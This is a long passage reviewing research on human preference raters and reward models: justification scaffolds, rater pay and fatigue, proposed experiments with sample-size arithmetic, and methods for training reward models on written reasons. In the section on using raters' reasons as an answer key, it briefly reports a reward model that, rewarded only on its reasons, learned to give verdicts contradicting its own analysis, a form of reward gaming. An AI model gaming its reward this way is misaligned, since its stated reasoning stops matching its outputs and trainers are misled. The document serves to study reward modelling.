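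All ten experts highlighted passages and took notes as they read. Seven then sorted their notes under headings, such as a lack of clarity about the study design, before writing full sentences. Their reasons therefore started from particular passages, which is what the guidance for raters is meant to achieve.

Paid raters have fewer of these difficulties than novice reviewers. Their guidance lists what to look for, their justifications are only one or two sentences long and need little organizing, and they don't have to worry about hurting a writer's feelings because they are reviewing a model's work. Like novices, they mainly lack subject knowledge, so projects still need to match raters to prompts and let them look things up.

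### Testing support for first-time reviewers

Sun and Chang then built a tool around the experts' habits. As the reviewer reads, it shows questions that GPT-4 has written about each section of the paper using the conference's review criteria. It also summarizes cited papers and suggests relevant ones that the paper doesn't cite. When the reviewer finishes taking notes, GPT-4 sorts them into an outline of strengths and weaknesses, which the reviewer uses to write the review.

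Sixteen novice reviewers each reviewed two short papers, one with the tool and one with a plain editor that included the conference guidelines and an example review. Two experts scored the reviews.

| | Plain editor | ReviewFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths named | 1.91 | 2.38 |
| Weaknesses named | 2.08 | 2.62 |
| Notes taken | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reading | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| Minutes spent writing | 15.7 | 15.5 |
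| Words in the review | 236 | 251 |

Participants found more strengths and weaknesses when they used the tool, but neither difference was statistically significant. They still struggled to suggest improvements, and constructiveness scores didn't rise significantly, but this matters little for preference rating.

The experts did score the reviews written with the tool as more comprehensive (p = 0.04), but this result is weaker than it looks. Their definition of "comprehensive" included having a summary, strengths and weaknesses, and the tool's outline supplied those headings. In an ordinary comparison of two conditions, the published test statistic (F = 3.55) would also give a p-value of at least about 0.06, not 0.04.

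The clearest effects were on behavior. Participants took more notes and spent 40% longer reading, and both differences were significant. If the tool improved the reviews, it probably did so by slowing people down. Raters can only slow down if the project pays for the extra time.

### Who rates AI responses

Paid raters can be more geographically varied than a group of students. Wang and colleagues used over 6,400 raters in 77 countries or regions for HelpSteer3-Preference. Among raters of general prompts, 57% were in the United States, 17% in the United Kingdom and 11% in Canada. The coding raters were more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

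Most of these people can't have rated many pairs for the dataset. It contains 40,476 pairs with three to five ratings each, or an average of 19 to 32 ratings per person. The true average is somewhat higher because the project discarded some pairs, and a few people probably did far more than the rest, as in the web search experiment. Boredom and habit are therefore mainly a concern for the busiest raters, but those raters may supply much of the data.

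According to leaked documents that Cox reported on in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), OpenAI's contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. The summary is useful in itself because it would show when two raters had understood the same request differently.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Some of them check the others' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide AI use. The rule makes sense for catching cheats, but it leaves an honest rater under suspicion with no feedback on how to write better.

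One person who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random or picked the worst one on purpose. A single account doesn't show how common this is, but no checklist or example will help with such a rater. Experiments with student volunteers probably include few people like this.

### Pay, time limits and instructions

Pay also varies widely. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions pay above $50 an hour on some assignments. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates, which may differ from what people earn. Rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents in December 2026 ranged from $24 to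 $300 an hour across platforms.

More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it covered other data work as well as preference rating, so the percentages may not describe a typical rating project.

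In 2023, Bloomberg found that people rating Google's chatbot Bard had as little as three minutes for some tasks, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. A communications specialist interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that her client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay when she went over it. She also said that the guidelines kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about them.

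The companies that supply raters describe working conditions more favorably. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI sets pay by skill and local living costs, and that Translated's active raters earn at least their local minimum wage. Both companies say raters can raise complaints. Yet Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement in a dispute partly over unpaid waiting time.

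Contact with the people who set the task may matter as much as pay. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups at IBM who wrote test conversations with a chatbot over about a year. The internal group could talk directly to the researchers, while an outside company passed messages to and from the other group. The internal group produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. However, the internal group was paid by the hour and the external group by the task, so pay could explain the difference in quality. Writing conversations is also harder than choosing between two responses.

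### Repetition and strain

The best recent data on long projects come from students, although they labeled tweets instead of rating AI responses. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh.

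Agreement among the three students depended most on how close together in time they labeled a tweet. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those labeled more than a day apart. Fatigue may also have contributed. Two of the students gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which can be a sign of inattention, though runs also lengthen if later tweets are more alike. The later batches were spread over more days and overlapped with university deadlines, so the data can't separate tiredness from interruptions or changing standards.

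The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high. Speed was therefore a poor warning sign of the later decline in agreement, and a rating project that monitors only speed could miss a similar one.

Practice can also improve people's work. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that crowd workers with more experience on its task gave better labels, although their work remained inconsistent. This doesn't prove that anyone improved, because careful workers may have stayed longer.

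Stress could cause a less obvious problem than carelessness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that difficult working conditions may change what raters prefer, and may change it in the same direction for many of them. The reward model would then learn from an average over the raters' states:

p̄ = E_s[σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))]

Suppose that raters who feel well choose the correct answer to a question about pasta 80% of the time, while raters under strain choose it only 60% of the time because they like the other answer's friendlier tone. If half the ratings come from each group, the correct answer wins 70% of the time. The reward model would then learn a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 between the two answers' scores, instead of the 1.39 it would learn from the first group alone. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only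 make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

The percentages in this example are invented, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on raters either. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. Their argument is still a good reason to record when raters worked and for how long, because a project needs those records to look for the effect.

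### What to expect from each scaffold

The differences between the groups suggest how each scaffold might perform with paid raters. Only some of these predictions have any evidence behind them.

| Scaffold | Prediction | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | Carries over well for factual prompts | Raters often have to pass a test on it and can lose work for ignoring it | Partial: the Skywork experiment improved labels by combining guidance with fact-checking, but didn't measure justifications |
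| Checklist or reminder | Helps at first, then fades over hundreds of tasks | People stop noticing a prompt that never changes | Indirect: agreement fell over time among the students labeling tweets, who had no checklist |
| Example critiques | Help less when raters already write good justifications | Experienced raters have less to learn from them | Mixed, and mostly opinion |
| AI comments on a draft | Raters accept more of them than volunteer reviewers do, including bad ones | Accepting a comment is the quickest way to finish | None from paid raters |
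| Responses split into claims | Still helps with long factual responses | Anyone can lose track of two long texts | Direct for choices in one short session, none for justifications |
| Any scaffold under a tight time limit | Little or no benefit | Using it takes time away from reading | Researchers have measured the extra time but not the lost benefit |

Raters may stop looking at a checklist because they have learned it. One participant in ReviewFlow started by answering every question, but later remembered what to think about in each section and rarely needed to look. If raters learn a checklist in this way, hiding it would do no harm. If they have merely stopped reading it, the quality of their justifications would already have fallen, and hiding it would again make no difference. Comparing justifications with and without the checklist can't distinguish these cases, so the project also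 needs raters who never had it.

The prediction about examples depends on whether raters are experts in the subject or in writing justifications. An expert reviewer told Sun and Chang that questions tailored to a paper would be "super useful" for novices, but that people with years of experience already knew the guidelines. This is one person's opinion, and the training video for grant reviewers helped both experienced and novice reviewers. Subject experts may also be new to writing justifications, and an example could show them how to explain an error they easily find.

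Time limits are the most serious threat, because reading alone takes longer than some raters have had. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the text before each response averages 2,638 characters and each response averages 1,695, so a rater has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,200 words, to read for each pair. At a typical 240 words a minute, reading takes five minutes, before any fact-checking or writing. A three-minute limit, like the one for some Bard tasks, would make raters skim, and a checklist would leave them even less time. The Bard tasks may have involved much shorter texts. A project can do this calculation for its own prompts before it sets a limit.

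Pay per task has a similar effect, even without a timer. Suppose a rater earns $1.25 for a pair that takes five minutes, or $15 an hour. A scaffold that adds one minute lowers this to $12.50 an hour unless the project raises the pay per pair, so raters would have good reason to rush through it.

### An experiment with paid raters

Nobody appears to have tested these scaffolds on the justifications of paid preference raters over several weeks. A project could do it as part of its normal work:

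1. Randomly assign raters to the ordinary form or to one with a checklist. Balance the groups for subject expertise and previous experience.
2. Keep both groups on their normal work for six weeks. Pay everyone by the hour, so that the checklist doesn't cut anyone's earnings.
3. In weeks one and five, mix 20 test pairs into each rater's work. Give both groups the same pairs, and swap the two sets between the weeks for half of the raters.
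4. Hide the checklist in week six and have everyone rate 20 more test pairs. If the checklist group still writes better justifications than the other group, the raters have formed a habit.
5. Have two coders score all the test justifications without knowing the rater's group or the week. Count a justification as good if it names a feature, gives a reason and gets its facts right.

The analysis should include everyone who started, even if they stopped using the checklist. It should also compare how many raters quit, because a checklist that drives away impatient raters would make the remaining group look better. Saving each rater's choices would show whether the checklist changed the preferences as well as the reasons.

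The required number of raters depends on how large an effect the project wants to detect. Suppose 30% of justifications are good with the ordinary form, and the project wants to be able to detect a rise to 45%. This is about two-thirds of the 23-point gain in CritiqueKit's successful experiment. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, the number of justifications per group is

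n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.45 and p̄ is their average, 0.375.

1. The first term is 1.96 × √0.46875 = 1.342.
2. The second is 0.84 × √0.4575 = 0.568.
3. Their sum is 1.910, which gives n = 1.910² / 0.15² = 162.

A sample of 162 justifications per group would be enough if each came from a different person. But if each rater writes 20, and justifications by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Each group then needs 162 × 6.7 ≈ 1,085 justifications, which means 55 raters. If a fifth of them might quit before the end, each group should start with 69.

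Collecting more justifications from each rater barely reduces the number of raters needed. With 100 justifications per person, each group would still need 50 raters, and the coders would have to read 5,000 justifications per group instead of 1,100. The number of raters needed depends much more on the correlation, rising from 24 per group at 0.1 to 86 at 0.5. A project can estimate its own correlation by coding a sample of its existing justifications before recruiting anyone.

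Testing whether the checklist's effect fades requires a separate sample-size calculation. Suppose the checklist raises the share of good justifications by 15 points in week one but only 5 points in week five. If raters' individual habits otherwise stay the same, each rater serves as their own comparison, and about 26 raters per group are enough to detect the 10-point drop. If their habits drift, so that a rater's tendency to write good justifications in week one correlates at only 0.7 with the same tendency in week five, the study needs about 92 per group. A project mainly interested in fading should plan for the larger number.

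Testing whether the checklist helps less under a tight time limit than under a generous one would require a larger experiment with four groups. If the gain is 15 points under the generous limit and zero under the tight one, detecting the difference would take about 109 raters per group, or 436 in total. Giving each rater tight limits on some randomly chosen days and generous limits on others would require fewer raters, but habits formed on the rushed days could carry over to the rest.

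## Training reward models on written reasons and testing whether they help

The standard reward model's loss doesn't use written justifications. Developers who want to use them have to train a different kind of model or use the text to improve their labels. Developers have tried five approaches.

| Role of the justification | What developers train | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | A generative reward model that writes a justification and then a verdict | Minimize −log p(justification and verdict, given the prompt and both responses) |
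| Answer key | A generative reward model that writes its own justification | Maximize a reward for the right verdict and for reasons that match the rater's |
| Source of criteria | A model that checks one response against one criterion | Minimize −log p(correct yes or no, given the prompt, response and criterion) |
| Feedback data | One model that criticizes a response and another that revises it | Minimize −log p(feedback, given the prompt and response) and −log p(revision, given the prompt, response and feedback) |
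| Means of auditing labels | An ordinary scalar reward model | Minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) on the corrected labels |

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text.

Auditing is the simplest approach because the reward model is trained only on labels, which reviewers have corrected using the written reasons. In the Skywork experiment, careful fact-checking improved a reward model, which suggests that auditing can help. The other four approaches take more work to build, so they should be compared with a model trained on audited labels as well as one trained on raw labels.

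### Imitating what raters wrote

HelpSteer2-Preference compares text and labels most directly. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a rater's justification, moving the verdict sentence to the end so that a program could identify the preferred response. They also trained versions on less text, and scalar reward models on the same pairs. The table gives the models' RewardBench scores.

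| What the model learned from | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original Llama model) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| One full justification per pair | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| Up to three full justifications per pair | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| Only the verdict sentence | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Only the label, "1" or "2" | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
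| Scalar model, direction of preference | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Scalar model, direction and strength | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The model trained on full justifications scored 4.6 points lower than the best scalar model in the table, but adding the raters' reasons accounts for only 0.3 points of that gap, which could easily be chance. The rest came from three earlier changes. Removing preference strength from the scalar model lowered the score by 1.2 points, switching to a generative model that outputs only the label lowered it by another 1.5, and having that model write a whole verdict sentence lowered it by another 1.6.

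Compared with the verdict sentence alone, the reasons raised the Chat-Hard score by 3.5 points but lowered the Chat score by 2.0 and the Safety score by 2.5. Chat-Hard tests whether the model can tell a great answer from a good one in ordinary conversation, and Wang and colleagues consider it the closest match to their training data. The reasons may therefore have helped the model judge pairs like those the raters saw, without helping it elsewhere.

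Using up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the overall score by 2 points, with almost all of the gain coming from Chat-Hard. Wang and colleagues think it helped to train the model on several lines of reasoning that lead to the same choice. Part of the gain could also come from the larger amount of training text. A project that already pays several people to rate each pair can keep all their justifications at no extra cost.

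Wang and colleagues warn against generalizing from these results because the raters wrote free-form justifications and the dataset had only about 6,600 general-purpose training tasks. They say a larger dataset or more structured justifications could lead to a different conclusion.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, published in 2025, Wang and colleagues argued that RewardBench was no longer useful for comparing strong reward models, because the best ones scored above 95%. They also found flaws in it, such as some math questions where the right answer appears in a box and the wrong one after a heading, so a model could pick the winner from the formatting. Math and code make up the Reasoning category, where the model trained on full justifications fell furthest behind.

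The 2025 project had over 40,000 pairs and stricter writing rules, but it didn't repeat the comparison. Wang and colleagues rewarded their generative model for matching the raters' scores and rankings, not for writing analysis that resembled theirs. With all the data, it scored 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for a scalar model. (RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench tests whether it can recognize correct answers to hard questions.) The human justifications can't explain the generative model's higher scores, because it never trained on them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of writing an analysis, because the generative model started from a different language model that had already learned to reason step by step.

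### Using the rater's reasons as an answer key

A generative reward model that is rewarded only for a correct verdict can be right half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever analysis came before the guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' analyses with HelpSteer3's human critiques. The analysis was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This mismatch was very rare in math problems, where it is hard to reach the right answer by accident.

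They also tested whether human critiques make such flaws easier to detect, using 49 analyses that they had labeled by hand. When GPT-5 mini judged the analyses directly, it was correct on 24 of them. When it compared their main points with the human critiques, the result was correct for 42. The sample is small, but the difference is large. A rater's reasons are apparently useful for checking a model's analysis, even if training a model to imitate them doesn't help.

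Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this idea into a training method. They used a language model to split HelpSteer3's human comments on each pair into a list of separate faults, merging duplicates and dropping vague statements. Their generative reward model then wrote its own list of reasons, in order of importance, before its verdict. Its reward was

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × AP

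where AP, or average precision, is high when the model's list contains the raters' reasons and puts them near the top. To calculate it, take each matching reason, find the share of reasons down to that point that match, add up these shares, and divide by the number of human reasons.

Suppose the raters gave two reasons for rejecting the second pasta answer: it gets the boiling point backwards, and its opening line adds nothing. The model generates three.

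1. If the first and third match, AP is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.
2. If the second and third match, AP is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.
3. If the model picks the wrong winner, its reward is 0 whatever it wrote.

Each human reason can match only one of the model's reasons, and vice versa, so a broad statement such as "Response 1 is better in every way" can't earn credit more than once. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own analysis.

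They compared this reward with one based only on the verdict, keeping the rest of the training the same.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, smaller model (14B) | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, larger model (30B) | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, smaller model | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, larger model | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Trained policy, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Trained policy, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |

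The last two rows show Arena Hard v2 scores for policies, the language models trained with each version of the larger reward model. On this benchmark, a language model judges the responses. The 7-point gain in creative writing is well outside the published margins of error, while the margins for hard prompts overlap.

Training on the verdict alone also made the reward model write more of the empty justifications that projects try to stop raters from writing. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included human reasons, that share fell to almost zero.

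This is the strongest evidence that text derived from human reasons can improve a reward model beyond what it learns from the labels, but it is weaker evidence that raters need to write well. The instructions for splitting the comments let the language model make vague statements concrete by adding details from the responses. If a rater wrote only that Response 1 was "more accurate", the language model could add the mistake about the boiling point from the pasta answers. Some of the specific detail in the answer key may therefore have come from the language model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does not compare good human justifications with poor ones, or human justifications with reasons written entirely by a model.

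The splitting instructions also keep only faults, so they would probably drop praise such as "The last line of the joke is funnier", even if it was the rater's real reason. A project using this method should either have its raters say what is wrong with the losing response or change the instructions to keep specific praise too.

### Extending a small set of human critiques

Most preference datasets have no written reasons, so several teams have tried to make more use of the reasons that exist. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues gave the reward model a reward of 1 for the right verdict, plus a bonus if the main points of its analysis were similar enough to those of a human critique. They then trained a second model to predict this bonus for pairs without critiques, and kept updating it as the reward model's writing changed.

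A simpler approach, which gave the bonus only to pairs with human critiques and used the verdict alone for the rest, produced worse results than using no bonus. The researchers attribute this to the inconsistent rewards. If a project collects justifications for only part of its data, adding them to the reward for that part could make results worse.

The predicted bonus helped on all seven benchmarks, but the published average overstates the gain. The table gives the smaller model an average of 64.8 with the bonus and 61.6 without it. The seven scores with the bonus average 63.4, which makes the gain 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

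They also trained a policy with each reward model. Four language models compared the two policies' responses, preferring the policy trained with the bonus 52% of the time and the other 39%, with the rest ties. The advantage ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points depending on the judge. The better policy wrote shorter responses, so a preference for longer responses can't explain its advantage.

*R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter reward. The model gets 1 if its verdict is right and another model finds that its analysis agrees with a reference, and 0 otherwise. A lucky guess therefore gets no reward, but the model also gets no partial credit for finding, for example, two of three important differences.

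The newest of these methods keeps more of the detail in human critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only labels. They first had a language model turn each human critique into a list of key points, then trained a second model to write such lists for new pairs. A third model marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's analysis. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the analysis scores

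q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An analysis that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57. If it left out the wrong point instead, it would score 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, so the model does better to omit a point than to make a false claim. As in the other methods, the score counts only if the verdict is right.

The key points are also used when every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, in which case all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. The training system then gives the model one of its failed attempts, along with the missing and incorrect points, and has it try again without telling it which response won. A successful attempt goes back into training.

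Li and colleagues found that this method beat both training on verdicts alone and the earlier method with predicted bonuses on all seven benchmarks, with both language models they tried. The second chance at failed pairs may explain part of the improvement over verdicts alone. The result is still encouraging for projects with a limited budget, because only a fifth of the pairs needed human critiques.

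### Turning feedback into yes-or-no criteria

Human-written feedback can also supply criteria for judging a single response. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew such criteria from HelpSteer3's longer comments on each response, not from its short justifications for preferences.

1. A language model reads a rater's comment and lists the criteria it mentions, such as "accuracy of information" or "includes inline comments".
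2. For each criterion, it quotes the supporting words from the comment and records whether the response meets it. A program rejects quotations that don't appear in the comment, even approximately.
3. The researchers drop criteria that a response only partly meets.
4. They keep a criterion only if the other raters mentioned something very similar.
5. The reward model learns to answer yes or no for each remaining criterion. Its score for a response is log p(yes) − log p(no).

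The fourth step reduced about 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and a majority agreed with the extracted criterion and answer in 88.9% of them, although the volunteers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa = 0.447).

On the same prompts and responses, the scalar criteria model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, while a Bradley-Terry model scored 78.5 and 68.9. However, during the test the researchers gave the criteria model the criterion that best fit each category of question, and the Bradley-Terry model had no such hint. When the criteria model was given "accuracy of information" for every question instead, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, so much of its advantage came from being given the best criterion for each category.

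That ability is useful because a developer can choose one criterion for legal advice and another for a bedtime story without training a new model. But it also makes it harder to tell what the results show about training on human text. A model trained only on whether raters found each response helpful scored 79.9 and 71.4 on the two benchmarks. When neither model got a tailored hint, the model trained on varied criteria did better on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other.

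The policy results have a similar problem. Training Qwen3-32B with a generative reward model that used the criteria raised its Arena Hard v2 score from 44.0 to 55.6, while training it with a scalar Bradley-Terry model raised it only to 47.5. But the generative model also reasons before answering, so the gap could come from the reasoning or the type of model and can't be attributed to the criteria alone.

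RLBFF may not benefit from specific comments. More than half of its criteria are a single word, such as "clarity". A comment that identifies the false claim about the boiling point and one that just calls Response 2 inaccurate could both become "accuracy: no". Requiring raters to agree could also remove the most valuable observations, such as a legal deadline that only one rater noticed. Wang and colleagues accept that the filter loses correct criteria in exchange for fewer mistaken ones.

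### HelpSteer3's feedback and edit models

Wang and colleagues trained HelpSteer3's feedback model on the same longer comments, and its edit model on revisions that a separate group of people wrote in response to those comments. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts an answer, the feedback model criticizes it, and the edit model rewrites it.

Training the edit model to imitate human edits worked poorly at first. People had left most of each response unchanged, so the model could get most of the words right by copying, and it returned about 30% of responses without any changes. Wang and colleagues fixed this by training a reward model to prefer good revisions over both unchanged responses and revisions that ignored the feedback, then using it to train the edit model further.

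The whole system raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 74.8, and a stronger model's from 85.0 to 87.0. The researchers also trained an edit model without any feedback to test whether the feedback mattered.

| Stronger model, without the extra training for edits | Arena Hard (difficult prompts) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (easy prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original response | 85.0 | 57.6 |
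| Edited without feedback | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Edited with feedback | 86.4 | 64.4 |

Feedback seems to have helped the edit model on difficult prompts and hurt it on easy ones. The 1.9-point advantage on Arena Hard is only suggestive, because the margins of error there are about 1.5 points in each direction.

People also compared the original responses with those from a larger version of the system, which drafted several answers and used more feedback. In the 44 valid comparisons, they preferred the larger version's response 16 times and the original 7 times, and found the rest about the same. A sign test gives p = 0.09, so this small evaluation is consistent with an improvement but doesn't establish one.

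For this system, raters should write a different kind of comment from the ideal preference justification. The comment has to identify what the edit model should change, so "replace the claim about the boiling point" is useful even though it doesn't compare responses. Wang and colleagues found that many of the feedback model's comments described a response without criticizing it. They got better results by generating more comments and choosing those with words such as "however", "improve" and "lack".

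### Justifications written by models

The methods above start from something a person wrote, even if a model rewrites it later. Other methods need only human labels, which are cheaper to collect, and have a model write and check the reasons.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, trained on HelpSteer3-Preference without using its written reasons. They collected eight model-written judgments of each pair and scored each justification from 0 to 1 in three ways:

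- **Soundness:** whether the evidence is real and each conclusion follows from it.
- **Coverage:** whether it addresses the important differences, which another model lists without seeing the justification.
- **Decision support:** whether the points that hold up are enough to justify the verdict.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. A justification with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43 instead of the 0.63 an ordinary average would give, so good coverage can't make up for false evidence.

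The system then builds training pairs of judgments. Some pairs contrast a right verdict with a wrong one. In others, both verdicts are right but one justification is clearly better, so the model can learn from differences that the labels don't capture. The model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better judgment relative to the worse one.

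With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 76.2 on RM-Bench and 52.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5 and 48.3 when the training pairs depended only on verdicts. Sun and colleagues counted a JudgeBench answer as right only if the model chose correctly in both orders of the responses. In a separate test with consistent verdicts in both orders, adding pairs in which both verdicts were right raised scores by 3.5 to 6.2 points. Those pairs also enlarged the training set, and the test did not include a version with the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

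Sun and colleagues then tested whether the justifications depended on the evidence. They edited one response to change an important point and checked whether the new justification changed to match. The share of justifications that changed accordingly rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama model and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen model. They caution that such results don't prove that a justification reflects how the model reached its verdict.

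The trained model's reasons also became more like those of human raters, although its training included no human-written reasons. Its score on a test that compares models' reasons with HelpSteer3's rose from 0.21 to 0.26. So some of the benefit of human justifications may be available without collecting any. How much is unclear, because none of these experiments compared training the same model on human-written and on model-written reasons for the same pairs.

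For image generation and editing, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, told a large model which of two images people had preferred and had it write a justification. Then they removed the label and asked the same model to pick the winner with the help of the justification. They kept the justification if the model picked the right image, which it did about 72% of the time. They then trained a smaller model to write both the justification and the verdict without seeing the label.

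The theory behind these steps treats the justification, z, as a hidden explanation for the label, y, given the images and request, x. Training tries to raise the following quantity:

E_q[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

q is the large model that knows the label, and P is the smaller model in training. The first term is high when the justification makes the label easy to predict, and the filter is meant to keep such justifications. The second term (KL) measures how much the two models' justifications differ, and training the smaller model on the filtered text reduces it.

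The resulting model agreed with people on 80.1% of image-editing comparisons in one benchmark, compared with 62.8% for a model that learned from the larger model without this process. The gain is large, but it doesn't show that the method would work as well for text.

For preference rating, the main danger is that the large model will justify a mistaken label. If careless raters preferred the second pasta answer, the large model could write that the answer "gives practical cooking advice", and that text would easily pass the filter because it points to the labeled winner. The method deliberately produces reasons after the choice, much as participants did in the choice-blindness experiment. These justifications may be good training material, but they can't show why the raters chose as they did, and a project can't use them to audit its labels.

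### A fair test of the justifications

None of these experiments varied how the raters wrote. They therefore can't show whether guidance, checklists and examples improve a reward model, or whether any improvement comes through the labels or through the text. A project could find out by randomly assigning similar raters to three groups:

- The first group only chooses between responses.
- The second also writes justifications on a plain form.
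- The third writes them with the project's checklist and example critiques.

All three groups should rate the same prompts and responses for the same number of paid hours. Suppose a choice takes 4 minutes, a justification adds 1 minute, and the scaffolds add another minute. With 1,500 hours per group and 5,000 pairs, the groups would produce 4.5, 3.6 and 3 ratings per pair. A fair test has to include the first group's extra ratings, because the project gives those up when it asks for reasons.

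The project then trains a generative reward model on each group's labels. For the two groups that wrote justifications, it also trains a version that is rewarded for giving reasons that match the raters', as in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Every version should start from the same language model and use the same training method. Comparing a scalar model trained on labels with a generative one trained on text would not show whether a difference came from the text or the model type.

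Suppose the five reward models agree with new human judgments as follows:

| What the raters did | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and text |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 70% | |
| Chose and wrote on a plain form | 71% | 73% |
| Chose and wrote with scaffolds | 73% | 77% |

In the middle column, requiring a justification improved the labels by 1 point, and the scaffolds improved them by another 2, despite the smaller number of ratings. The text of the justifications can't have contributed to these gains, because none of these models was given it.

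Comparing the numbers across each row shows that the text added 2 points with the plain form and 4 with the scaffolds, so the scaffolds made the text more useful as well as improving the labels. If the two numbers in each row had been the same, the project could have kept the scaffolds to improve the labels and left the text out of training. If the scaffolds had lowered the numbers in the middle column, they would have distracted the raters or left too few ratings. Training again on exactly three ratings per pair from every group would help distinguish these explanations.

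Two more training runs would test whether the human text matters. In one, a language model writes justifications from the same labels, without seeing what the raters wrote. If these work just as well, there is no reason to pay for human text as training data, though it may still be useful for auditing. In the other, each pair gets a justification from a different pair with the same winner. If the reward model still improves, the gain has little to do with what the raters wrote. In all of these runs, the program that processes the justifications shouldn't have access to the responses, or it could fill in details that the raters left out.

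The new human judgments should come from people who weren't in any of the three groups and who don't use the scaffolds. Otherwise, a reward model could score well simply by learning to overlook whatever the checklist leaves out. Experts should check the factual questions, and several people should judge the stories and jokes.

The test set has to be larger than JudgeBench, which has only a few hundred pairs. If exactly one of two reward models is right on 15% of pairs, detecting a 3-point difference in their accuracy takes about 1,300 pairs (for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Detecting whether the text helped 2 points more with scaffolds than without them takes nearly 6,000, because that comparison involves four models. The project should also train each model several times, since random differences between training runs can be as large as the effect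 it is trying to detect. Each group also needs many raters, because a few unusually good ones could create a difference between groups that more test pairs wouldn't correct.

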